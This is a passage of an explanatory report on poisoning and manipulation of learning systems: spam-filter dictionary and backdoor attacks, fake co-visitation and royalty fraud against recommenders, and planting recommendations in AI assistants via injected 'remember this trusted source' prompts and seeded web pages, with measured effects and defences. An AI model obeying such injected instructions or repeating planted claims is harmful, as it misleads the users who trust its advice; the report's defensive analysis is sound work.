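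Such a limit takes few resources to run, and it raises the number of accounts an attack needs from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Determined spammers can get that many. Taylor and colleagues described spammers who created thousands of accounts with programs and had people solve the CAPTCHAs, and Bursztein described a busy black market in accounts. The limit also gives less weight to reports from users who report spam diligently. The trade-off over speed is harder. A phishing campaign can change by the hour, so Taylor and colleagues wanted a filter that adapts to relatively few examples, but relatively few false reports can also make such a filter go wrong.

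### A dictionary sent as spam

A poisoner can also do harm without any false labels, as the "invoice" example showed. In Nelson and colleagues' laboratory demonstration with SpamBayes, the attacker can write anything in the body of the attack emails but has little control over the headers. The attacker tries to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that the victim switches it off, which lets all spam through.

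In the simplest version, each attack email contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The filter learns that all these words occur in spam. Take a word that appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails, such as the name of a small supplier. Its raw score is 0, a strong sign of legitimate mail. Then 100 dictionary emails join the spam. The word now occurs in 100 of 5,100 spam emails, or 1.96%, and still in 0.4% of the legitimate ones, so that

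score(*w*) = 0.0196 / (0.0196 + 0.004) ≈ 0.83.

The supplier's name now counts as evidence of spam. Averaging with a neutral value, as described earlier, hardly changes this because the name has now appeared in 120 emails.

The scores of very common words barely change. A word that occurs in 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate emails goes from 0.5 to just over 0.501, and SpamBayes ignores it before and after. A word that appears in 1,000 legitimate emails and no spam rises only to about 0.09. But every word that appears in no spam and fewer than 98 legitimate emails ends up on the spam side of neutral. Names, projects and technical terms tend to fall in this group, and the filter relies on such words to recognise ordinary mail.

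The researchers tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, 52,790 of them spam, based on mail from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on about 10,000 messages at a time and measured its errors on emails left out of the training data. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training messages, the filter became so inaccurate that it would have been useless to most users. The most effective practical version of the attack used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, and made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Usenet list worked better than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

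The attack is more conspicuous than the 1% figure makes it look. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as much text as all the other mail combined. A filter could learn from no more than, say, 1,000 words of each message. An attacker would then need about 100 emails to cover the dictionary once, and roughly 10,000 to match the effect of the original 101. The limit would be easy to add, and only unusually long emails would lose some of their training value. It would not end the attack, because a shorter list of well-chosen words can still do damage, and Nelson and colleagues expected attackers to adapt to checks on size.

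Another defence moves the filter's thresholds. The dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when all the scores are too high. The defence trains a filter on half of the available mail and uses the other half to choose new thresholds. In tests, no legitimate email was classified as spam, but even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training mail, almost all spam was marked "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

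### An attack on one future email

The focused attack is meant to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses words the email will contain, for example the names of the rival firm, its staff and its products, and sends them to the victim in messages that the victim will label as spam. Guessing is easier if the bids follow a common template. The victim's other mail arrives almost as usual, so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect the filter.

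Nelson and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with one legitimate email as the target and a mailbox of 5,000 emails, half of them spam. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the target's words got the filter to reclassify 60% of the targets as "unsure" or spam. With 100 attack emails and half of the words, the attacker changed the verdict on 32%. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets. The paper also equates 300 emails with 16% of the original training mail, although it would be 6% of a 5,000-message mailbox.

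Even the weaker results would matter to a company that loses a contract. But the attacker has to know that the email is coming and get dozens or hundreds of messages into the training data before it arrives. The victim also has to miss the email in the spam folder. A bidder could defeat the attack, without any change to the filter, by phoning to confirm receipt.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

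The defence mentioned earlier, which discards any message that makes the filter worse, tests each message on small samples. Nelson and colleagues drew 20 emails for training and 50 for testing, then compared filters trained with and without the message. They did this five times and averaged the results. Because the training set was so small, a single harmful message had a large effect.

They tried the test on 120 ordinary spam emails and 15 times on each of seven versions of the dictionary attack. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two therefore separated attack messages from ordinary spam without error. But the gap is not very wide, and an attacker who knew of the test might spread the dictionary over more emails so that each did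 less harm.

Focused attacks passed the test because they affect too few messages to show up reliably in a sample of 50. A dictionary email raises the scores of words in nearly every message, so the damage appears in almost any sample of that size. An email full of a rival firm's product names affects only messages that mention those products. If none of the 50 test emails mentions them, filters trained with and without the attack email give almost the same results, and the test misses the attack. A company could add last year's bids to the test emails, but it would have to guess correctly what an attacker might want to block.

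The test also requires several small training runs for each incoming message. One office could manage that, but a large provider would probably have to test only suspicious messages or test messages in groups.

### Comparing the new filter with the old

Providers can also check the retrained filter before deploying it. Bursztein recommends running it on the same traffic as the old filter, without letting it act on the mail, and comparing their verdicts. He also advises keeping a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly.

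Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes a laboratory test of such checks, in which the security company Kaspersky attacked its own model, DeepQuarantine. The model holds back suspicious emails until the rest of the filter has received newer rules. It examines technical headers, including the order of the header lines and the format of the message's identifier, and it is trained on labels that the rest of the filter assigns automatically. An attacker who wants to delay a company's mail can send obvious spam with headers that imitate that company's. The filter correctly labels these messages as spam, and the model learns to associate those headers with spam.

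The model became strongly biased towards holding back the company's mail only when more than 5% of the training data was poisoned. With 100 million training emails, that means more than five million messages, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect. The researchers then put a date in the message identifier so that the model would hold back the company's mail on that day only. This is a backdoor attack, in which the model gives wrong results only when a chosen marker is present. It required poisoning 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 of 100 million emails.

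Neither attack noticeably changed the two usual measures of quality, the share of the model's spam verdicts that were correct and the share of spam it caught. One company's mail is too small a part of the total to affect them. The researchers had also put the same proportion of poisoned emails into the test data as into the training data, as would happen if both came from the same stream of mail, so calling those emails spam counted as correct. A golden dataset avoids this problem because attackers cannot add to it. But someone has to keep it up to date as mail changes, and it can only reveal damage to the kinds of mail it includes.

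Kaspersky had more success comparing the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail. It used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. If one legitimate email in 1,000 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the others stay the same, the distance is 0.0008. To learn how much variation was normal, the researchers compared models trained on clean mail from different periods. The measure then detected the poisoned models, with one exception.

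The exception was a backdoor whose marker was a date a year in the future. No message in the test data carried that date, so the new model behaved normally in every comparison. Running the old and new models side by side would have helped only if it had gone on for a year. Kaspersky concluded that defenders need to audit the training data for possible markers. Removing dates from the identifiers before training would remove this marker, but also any useful information the dates hold.

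Checking models before release is now part of commercial practice. Proofpoint (2026) reports that it runs new threat detection models alongside the current ones on live traffic, requires them to do better than those on labelled test data, and keeps earlier versions so it can restore them. A person must approve each change. These steps should catch the broad damage that a dictionary attack causes. They also protect against ordinary training mistakes, which makes the expense easier to justify. A focused attack could still get past them. Proofpoint says it is still working on automated detection of anomalies in training data.

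### Choosing what to learn from

The remaining option is to select the data and its labels more carefully. Experiments from 2026 on malware detectors and a web firewall are relevant because these systems also learn from material that attackers can supply. The experiments do not involve user reports, so they cannot show how well Gmail's kind of defence works.

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) tested malware detectors that retrain on incoming files. Altered malware did harm when it was labelled "benign" in the training data, but performance stayed stable when the labels were correct. This suggests that a mail provider can reduce the risk by checking "not spam" reports against other evidence before learning from them. Such checks would not stop the dictionary attack, in which correctly labelled spam did the damage. In the malware experiment, a filter made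 up of several models removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered samples, but it also removed 15.5% of the clean data, a considerable loss for a system that needs fresh examples.

Attackers can also corrupt labels that come from other security products. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a laboratory attack on detectors that take their labels from antivirus software. The researchers prepared files that Microsoft Defender would mislabel. Detectors trained on these files then misjudged chosen targets, and the attack could make malware look harmless or harmless programs look malicious. MITRE ATLAS records a similar case outside the laboratory, in which someone uploaded altered ransomware samples to a shared platform. Several security companies began to classify the samples as that ransomware, even though most of the samples would not run.

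*WAPP* (2026) tested a web firewall that learns from live traffic what people normally type into a form. With 800 clean examples for a login field, the learned rules blocked all ten test attacks, but the protection failed completely when 1% of the training data, about eight entries, was poisoned. A filter that selected trustworthy traffic, combined with other checks, prevented this in the cases the researchers measured, even at 10% poisoning. The researchers caution that such resistance does not make the rules usable, because a firewall also has to let legitimate entries through. A spam filter faces the same constraint. If it learns only from long-standing accounts and familiar senders, it is harder to poison, but it has fewer examples of what new customers write and is slower to recognise a new kind of spam.

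## How are recommendation systems manipulated with fake users and clicks?

Recommenders, the systems that choose which videos, products or songs to show people, learn mostly from their users. An attacker who poses as many users can therefore poison a recommender with false ratings, views or purchases. A spammer does something similar by clicking "Not Spam" on junk mail to mislead a filter that learns partly from its users. Fake activity can also raise or lower figures that matter in themselves, such as an app's average rating or the number of plays that determines a musician's pay.

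### Learning from ratings

One kind of recommender predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar taste. The site keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of the table is empty because people rate only a few items. To predict a user's missing rating for an item, the program finds users with similar ratings and averages the ratings they gave that item.

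Suppose the two closest matches gave a film 2 and 3 stars, so the predicted rating is 2.5. If an attacker adds three accounts that match just as closely and give the film 5 stars, the prediction rises to (2 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 4, which may be enough to put the film on the person's list.

The fake accounts have to resemble real users, or the program will not match them with anyone. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the simplest approach, in which the attacker uses a rule of thumb to choose what else each account rates. In a "bandwagon" attack, for example, the accounts also give high ratings to very popular items. Newer methods use an optimisation algorithm or a neural network to generate the fake users' behaviour.

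*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) gives "shilling" as another name for attacks with false ratings. A shill is someone who poses as a satisfied customer. The idea goes back to at least 2004, when Lam and Riedl published *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. Yang, Gong and Cai cite that paper in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017) among the studies that showed recommender systems are vulnerable to such attacks.

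Many recommenders now rely more on what people view or buy than on ratings. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) focuses on this data, called implicit feedback, because it is common in practice. Views are also easy to fake, since a program only has to open a page.

### Learning from items viewed together

A recommender can also count how often people view two items in the same session. Let V(A) be the number of visits to item A, and J(A, B) the number of times that people visited both A and B. According to Yang and colleagues, YouTube's engineers published this measure of similarity in 2010:

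similarity(A, B) = J(A, B) / (V(A) × V(B)).

The division keeps widely viewed items from appearing on every list. The site shows the items most similar to A beside it. At the time of the study, YouTube usually showed 20.

Suppose A is a popular video. The last video on its list, B, has 4,000 visits, 200 of them joint visits with A. An attacker wants to replace B with an obscure video, T, which has 100 visits and none in common with A. The attacker's program opens A and T together *m* times. V(A) appears in both similarities and cancels out, so T overtakes B when

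*m* / (100 + *m*) > 200 / 4,000 = 0.05.

Six fake joint visits are enough, no matter how popular A is. Amazon's published formula divides by the square root of V(A) × V(B), which favours obscure items less. With the same numbers, the attacker would need 38 fake joint visits.

YouTube left out videos with too few visits. If the minimum were 500, as in Yang and colleagues' simulations, T would need 400 more visits, but only some would have to be joint visits with A. Once T has 500 visits, 26 joint visits put it on A's list, because 26 / 500 is 0.052. The attacker can divide the 400 visits among 15 popular videos and get T onto all of their lists, provided the last places on those lists are no harder to win than B's.

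### A live test on five websites

Yang and colleagues tested this attack on the live recommenders of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to push off other items' recommendation lists. They spent about a week estimating values they could not see, such as the minimum number of visits, and then attacked for three weeks.

A single computer opened pairs of pages in the same browser session. On YouTube it made about 2,400 of these fake joint visits every 12 hours, and let each video play for about three minutes to make the visit more likely to count. The researchers varied the timing and the items, and switched among more than 100 internet addresses through a service that charged about $10 a month. Every 12 hours the program checked the results and, if necessary, chose new "anchors", the items whose recommendation lists it was trying to enter.

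On average, each promoted YouTube video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 anchor videos, which together had over 600,000 views. The attack worked on more than half of the anchors it targeted. On Yelp, a promoted business appeared in the lists of more than 20 restaurants on average, and on LinkedIn a promoted profile rose about 15 places. Pushing an item off a list took more fake visits than adding one, because the attacker cannot delete real joint visits and has to raise several lower-ranked items above it.

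The attack was less successful on eBay. Yang and colleagues attribute this to eBay hiding the number of views, so they had to guess how many fake visits each anchor needed. The two sites differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for hiding view counts. The researchers' simulation with 100,000 items is more informative. The attack reached about 40% fewer people when the site showed only a range, such as 2,000 to 4,000 views. Showing a range would be easy, though viewers would lose some information. But even attackers who saw only the recommendation lists were almost a third as effective as attackers with full knowledge.

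The study measured places on lists and does not report how many people clicked on the promoted items. It also did not test recommendations based on purchases, because the researchers would have had to buy the products. Sellers who buy their own product get most of the money back, but they would also have to buy the popular item each time. A shop can therefore make this attack much more expensive by counting purchases instead of views, although new products have few purchases to count.

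By the time the study appeared, Google had described a more complex YouTube system based on deep learning, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, by Huang, Mu and colleagues, was later the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on deep learning recommenders.

### Fake plays for real royalties

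Between 2017 and 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected millions of dollars in royalties by having programs play songs that almost no people heard. He targeted the play counts that streaming services use to divide royalties. Recommendations would have been of little use to him because he did not need real listeners.

A streaming service generally pays a fixed percentage of its revenue into a pool and divides the pool in proportion to plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million a month and there are 200 million genuine plays, worth half a cent each. Twenty million fake plays would take about $91,000 from the pool, and each genuine play would earn 9% less. The loss falls on other musicians, since the service pays out the same percentage as before and even collects subscription fees from the fake accounts.

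The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), alleges that Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to register accounts under invented names. He used family plans, the cheapest way to buy several subscriptions, and paid with debit cards in the same invented names. Rented cloud computers played the music in browser tabs, and private network services hid that he ran all the accounts from his home.

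In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate that his 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 in total. At half a cent per play, that would bring in $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. In one month of 2023 they produced 80.9 million plays, or about 2.7 million a day, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

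In March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Cooke (*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026) calls it the first US conviction for streaming fraud and reports that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. The indictment put the royalties at more than $10 million. Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (WWAY, *North Carolina Man admits guilt in AI-driven music streaming fraud scheme*).

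Companies had suspected Smith years earlier. In March 2018 a distributor, which delivers musicians' songs to streaming services, warned him that one of his songs showed signs of fake plays. That October, after reports from several services, the distributor planned to withdraw all his releases. In March 2019 a streaming service told a different distributor that it believed he had committed fraud. Smith denied everything and demanded proof. In March 2023 he promised yet another distributor that he would not fake any plays.

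Part of the industry had therefore detected the fraud within about two years, but Smith could continue through other companies. Identity checks and a shared record of customers removed for fake plays would have made it much harder for him to continue, and neither needed new technology. However, identity checks would add work for every musician who uploads a song, and if one service wrongly suspected a musician, the shared record could shut them out everywhere.

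### Why volume limits miss thinly spread activity

A volume limit compares one count, such as the plays of a song or the visits from an internet address, with a threshold. An attacker can stay below it by dividing the activity among more songs or addresses. If Smith had put all 661,440 daily plays on one song, an unknown musician would suddenly have had a hit. Spreading them over 10,000 songs gives each song about 66 plays a day. Plenty of legitimate songs get that many, so a threshold low enough to catch Smith's songs would also flag legitimate ones.

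Smith explained the method in an email of October 2018: "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams." His own catalogue was far too small. That year he began working with the head of an AI music company, who eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of generated songs. Smith gave them random titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and invented artists, such as "Calorie Screams". A billion plays spread over 50,000 songs would be about 20,000 per song, or only about 11 a day over five years. The indictment suggests a total of only a couple of plays per song, which is far too low.

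The accounts were easier to spot than the songs. An account that plays 636 songs a day starts one about every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. A service could have refused to pay for more than, say, 200 plays per account per day. But Smith could still have reached the same total with about 3,300 accounts, and he later had three times that many.

Adding up activity across many songs or accounts can reveal fraud that a limit on each one misses. However many songs Smith used, the royalties went to him. A service or royalty collector that totalled plays by the person paid would have seen hundreds of thousands of plays a day for a musician with no visible audience. To hide this, Smith would have needed many false recipients, each with a bank account, and bank accounts are harder to get than email addresses. This check would help less on a video site where the attacker wants only attention,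 because there may be no payment to trace.

### One-star ratings for the CNN app

In 2017, a group of users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, tried to lower the CNN app's rating in Google's and Apple's app stores by giving it thousands of one-star ratings. An app's rating also affects its ranking. Bursztein describes the incident as one of the most egregious misuses of user feedback that Google saw that year, but does not report how far the app fell.

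The effect of such a campaign depends on how many ratings an app already has. If an app has 50,000 ratings averaging 4.2 stars, 5,000 new one-star ratings lower the average to 3.9. If it has only 5,000 ratings with the same average, they lower it to 2.6. A small developer is therefore much easier to hurt than a large news company.

The people who rated CNN's app may have been using their own genuine accounts, in which case a check for bots would have found nothing wrong. An app store could give more weight to ratings from people who have used the app for some time, which would discount most ratings from people who install it only to rate it. But it would also discount ratings from people who delete a broken app after five minutes, whose warnings other customers need.

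Bursztein advises against letting user feedback trigger a penalty directly. The store should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence. For instance, it could hold back a sudden burst of one-star ratings until someone has checked whether a recent update broke the app. If the update did break it, more people will install the faulty app during the delay.

### What a fake account costs and what it earns

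Yang and colleagues found no CAPTCHAs on the five sites they attacked and suggest showing one to anyone who makes more visits in a few minutes than ordinary users do. This would be easy to add, but it would slow, not stop, an attacker who pays people to solve the puzzles or divides the visits among many addresses.

They also recommend giving more weight to registered users and limiting how many joint visits each user can contribute for any pair of items. Weighting alone achieved little at eBay, which already favoured registered users, because the researchers registered ten accounts by hand. The limit, like the one on "not spam" reports, only raises the number of accounts an attack needs. If each account could add only one joint visit per pair, the attacker in the earlier example would need 26 accounts to get T onto A's list. The attacker could easily buy these accounts and reuse them for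 the other 14 popular videos.

A higher price for accounts may not deter an attacker who earns far more from each account than it costs. Smith estimated in 2017 that an account brought in about $95 a month. A place on a family plan cost a few dollars. Between about 2020 and 2023, he spent more than $1.3 million of his royalties on the cards that paid for accounts and still made a large profit. Prices high enough to stop him would also have driven away honest subscribers.

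A site can also give more weight to accounts with a long history. An attacker then has to keep accounts for months before they become useful, or buy old or stolen ones. This would have worked better against a quick campaign than against Smith, whose scheme ran for years. It would be unfair to new users, whose views and ratings would count for less, and would hurt new sellers and musicians, whose first audience often includes people who joined the site because of them.

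### Finding accounts that act together

Accounts that look normal individually may look suspicious as a group. Two honest listeners may have 50 hits in common, but they are unlikely to share 300 songs that hardly anyone else plays. Smith's accounts had to play his songs, so a service could have looked for groups of accounts that shared many obscure tracks. An attacker can hide the overlap by mixing in popular songs, but the royalties from those plays go to other people, so even an imperfect detector can make the fraud less profitable.

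Card details can also link accounts. Smith's debit cards came from a company that typically issues them to businesses for their employees. Thousands of supposed family subscriptions paid for with such cards would have been odd, whatever music the accounts played. But a small employer may pay for subscriptions the same way, so the cards justify investigating an account but not closing it.

*Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020), a laboratory demonstration, tested whether better-designed fake users would avoid detection. In one attack, an optimisation algorithm chose what the fake users clicked. They differed only marginally from normal users in the popularity of the items they clicked. But the fake users could still form clusters when a recommender represented all users as points on an internal map, with similar users close together. An analyst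 who had identified a few fake users could look for others among their neighbours.

This does not show how well such a detector would work on a large site. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors*, point out that most detection methods assume the defender already knows certain properties of the attack. The study of the five websites proposed looking for obscure items that suddenly gain many joint visits, but the researchers could not test this because they lacked the sites' records of when visits took place.

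Honest people also act together. Fans may agree to play a new album all day, and a teacher may send 30 pupils to the same two videos. If a site bans every cluster of accounts it finds, it will ban some honest users. If it instead counts a cluster's activity as that of a few people, honest users are harmed less by mistakes, and an attacker gains little from adding accounts to the cluster.

### Waiting before counting

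The recommendation lists in the live test took 24 to 48 hours to respond to fake visits. This slowed the researchers' feedback but did not stop them, because their program could keep checking for three weeks. A delay protects a recommender only if the site uses the time to find and remove fake activity before the system learns from it. A two-week delay would give the site a much better chance of doing so, but it would make news recommendations almost useless and slow the spread of new songs.

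Waiting is less of a problem with payments. Streaming services share out revenue monthly, so they can examine plays before paying for them without changing what anyone hears. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that distributes certain royalties to American songwriters, halted Smith's payments and confronted him. It could cut off that part of his income without identifying every fake account. But an honest songwriter whose payment is frozen by mistake may be unable to pay rent, so the organisation needs to resolve disputes quickly.

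### Payment rules that remove the profit

Smith's scheme worked because an account that cost a few dollars could draw about $95 a month from a shared pool. Limiting each account to 200 paid plays a day would have reduced this to about $30, which is still a good return. A service could instead divide each subscriber's fee only among the musicians that subscriber plays. A fake account would then earn at most its own fee minus the service's share, so Smith would have lost money on every subscription.

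This rule works without a detector, and an attacker cannot get around it by spreading the plays over more songs. It would not stop someone who hijacked real subscribers' accounts, since the victims would be paying the fees. Services would also have to renegotiate their contracts. Honest musicians whose fans play music all day would earn less than they do from a shared pool, while those whose fans listen only occasionally would earn more. Preventing fraud alone may not justify the change.

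### When a rival supplies the fake activity

If a site punishes whoever benefits from fake activity, an attacker can get a competitor punished by buying fake activity for them. Bursztein reports "countless cases" in which attackers boosted legitimate content, either to cover their own tracks or to get Google to penalise innocent people. Hundreds of fake likes on a photo therefore don't prove that its owner bought them. Smith used a similar excuse, falsely claiming that he had hired promotion companies that said they were legitimate, but the same claim could be true of another musician.

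The safer response is to remove the fake plays, likes or ratings from the count and leave the owner's account alone, so that an innocent owner loses nothing. A guilty owner loses the money spent on the fakes but can try again, so a site that never punishes anyone will face repeated attempts. Before it closes an account or keeps someone's earnings, however, the site needs evidence that connects the owner to the fake users. According to the indictment, the money for Smith's debit cards came from a bank account that he controlled. Prosecutors could follow those transfers, but a streaming service would normally see only the cards.

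## How do companies plant recommendations in AI assistants?

Fake listeners and fake reviews work on recommenders that count what people do. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot work mainly from text, so a company can write the recommendation it wants and try to get it into the text the assistant reads.

An assistant is built around a language model, which writes an answer by continuing the text it receives. When someone asks for a good hotel, the names in the answer can come from the model's training, from web pages, or from notes the assistant keeps about the user.

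### Training, web pages and stored notes

A language model learns from its training text which brands people mention and praise. A company could publish flattering pages and hope that the developer uses them to train the next model. This would be poisoning in the ordinary sense, but the company might wait months for that model and could hardly tell whether its pages had made any difference.

A company can get quicker results by planting the recommendation in a web page. Many assistants run a search, add text from the results to the model's input next to the user's question, and have the model answer from both. The company needs a page that ranks well in that search, and it can check the effect by asking the assistant. This does not change the model, so it is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

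An assistant with a memory feature saves notes such as "prefers short answers" and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. A company that gets a sentence into these notes may influence the assistant's answers weeks later without ranking in any search.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Microsoft (2026) found companies writing to assistants' memories through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Each button links to an assistant's website, and the link ends with text that the assistant treats as the user's own message. The message contains a request for a summary of the page, which the user gets, and a request to remember the company, for example as "a trusted source for citations".

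Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to assistants in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts told the assistant to remember a full sales pitch. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, such as the CiteMET software package, that generate the buttons for any website.

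These incidents were malicious because the companies acted for gain, but Microsoft counted only attempts. It did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or whether anyone received different advice as a result. Its evidence that the method can work is an example in which the assistant's saved notes ended up listing a fictional website as a trusted source. Microsoft also counted only links sent by email, so its count doesn't measure how common the buttons are on the web.

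Web pages can also plant notes in an assistant's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a page becomes a stored "fact" that an assistant uses in unrelated tasks weeks later. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* (Pal, 2026) reports that researchers planted false memories with an attack called GhostWriter. Advertisers have also changed the standing instructions that some assistants follow. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes software that rewrites these instructions in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex to make it promote another company's service.

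### Pages written for assistants to repeat

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested the web page route on live products. He published an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a made-up championship. It took 20 minutes to write. Within a day Gemini, ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for this topic, so Germain's page had little competition.

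On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a live test in a more crowded market. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband, the Apollo 9, and used software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site to produce reviews by fictional customers and experts. China Media Project (2026) reports that a popular chatbot recommended the product within hours and that several others did so three days later. Caixin Global (2026) puts the number of fake articles at just over ten. When members of the public asked a chatbot about smart wristbands, it told them about the Apollo 9's "quantum-entanglement sensors", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026).

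CCTV's investigation found that companies were already mass-producing promotional articles in this way (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). The trade calls this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation.

### How far planted text moves a product

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) measured in a laboratory demonstration what a business can gain by editing one page that an assistant already reads. The researchers asked two Claude models four questions, such as which are the top five restaurants in a city, and saved the web pages that the models found. They then chose a real business that had ranked last or not at all, altered one page that mentioned it, and gave the model the same pages again in the same order. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, also wrote all the alterations. It had up to 20 attempts with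 each of 23 techniques and saw the resulting ranking after each attempt.

The business came first in 62 of 124 trials. It never came first in 160 repetitions with the original pages, so chance does not explain the result. When the researchers tried the successful texts again in new conversations, the business came first 94% of the time with the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 58% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5.

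Plain claims worked better than commands. The business ranked first in 10 of 12 trials when the visible text asserted that it was the best or included it in a ranked list, but in 2 of 12 when the text instructed the model to rank it first.

The 50% success rate probably overstates how well the attack would work in practice. About a quarter of the trials used only techniques that had already done well, and without those trials the rate was 43%. Only 12 trials succeeded at the first attempt, and a business that needs several attempts may have to wait for an assistant to read each new version of its website. The researchers also supplied the altered page directly, so the business did not have to compete for a place in the search results.

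For *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved search results about 225 real products and replaced the most prominent brand with an invented one. When the top three pages were altered, 12 models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases. In a smaller test with one altered page at the top, the two most easily fooled models recommended it in 27% of cases. The same page further down had almost no effect. In more than half of the searches, the top result came from a site where any account holder can post, such as a forum, so a company may not need a well-known website of its own.

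Models were fooled least often about phones and computers (23% on average) and most often about dining (82%). Luo and Chen found that the models resisted better in categories where they agreed on which real brands to recommend when given no web pages. Local restaurants and small new firms have the most to gain from planted text, because the model learned little in training that would contradict it.

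### When marketing becomes an attack

Sellers have always written flattering descriptions, and the size of the effect does not separate those from attacks. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, compared the two on 729 items, mostly products, in lists of seven to ten. They measured the gain in rank as

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (items in the list − 1).

On Llama 3.1, a small open model, the best ordinary rewrite moved items up by an average of about one place in a list of ten (a gain of 0.125). The best attack, which tested many versions against the model, moved them up by an average of about 1.6 places (0.179). The rewrite moved an item to first place in 22% of cases, and the attack did so in 24%.

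Concealment is a better test. The companies behind the summary buttons may not have lied, but they hid an instruction inside what the user thought was only a request for a summary. The instruction then continued to affect conversations unrelated to the page. Users can't discount a note they don't know exists, as they could an advertisement they recognise. Microsoft reasonably compares the method to adware, software that shows unwanted advertisements.

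False claims can make promotion illegitimate even without concealment or persistence. Anyone could read the pages about the Apollo 9, but the product did not exist. A hotel that calls itself the best in town on its own website is a harder case, because readers know whose opinion it is, but an assistant can repeat the claim without saying where it came from. In one of Caville and colleagues' trials, a tour operator's page carried an invented rating. The assistant wrote that the operator "markets itself as" top-rated when it came second, but stated the rating as a fact when it came first.

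Google's spam rules now cover some attempts to plant recommendations. PPC Land reports that by May 2025 companies were getting into Google's AI summaries by publishing lists that ranked themselves first. A year later Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" to its definition of spam. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes the change as a clarification of existing policy. The threat of removal from Google's results may deter a hotel with a long-standing website, but it is much less of a deterrent to someone who can set up ten new sites in an afternoon.

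### Keeping planted notes out of memory

The summary buttons worked by presenting a company's words as the user's. Assistants commonly try to separate the user's instructions from the text of web pages, and Microsoft lists this among Copilot's protections. But the separation fails if the system labels text from a link as the user's. The assistant has to record that the text came from a link, and then refuse to follow any instruction in that text to save something.

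This rule would have removed the step that all 50 prompts depended on, so providers whose assistants saved notes from links could have avoided these attacks. Summaries would still work, and only the few people who want a link to change their settings would lose anything. The danger was known, since MITRE ATLAS already listed memory poisoning when Microsoft published its findings.

An assistant could instead ask before it saves anything. The question has to show the exact note and its origin, because "Save this preference?" gives the user too little information. Asking also protects against hidden text in pages and documents, which the rule for links does not cover. But frequent questions would be a nuisance, and people who see them all day tend to click "yes". To limit them, the assistant could ask only when the note didn't come from a request the user typed.

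Copilot lets users view and delete their saved notes, and Microsoft advises them to do so from time to time. This helps with cleanup, but the list is several menus deep, and a note calling some website a trusted source looks harmless. More people would notice such a note if the assistant displayed it beside every answer it influenced, though this would add some clutter.

Organisations can also use searches supplied by Microsoft to check their email for assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The searches are easy to run, but a company planting recommendations can avoid the listed words, as spammers do.

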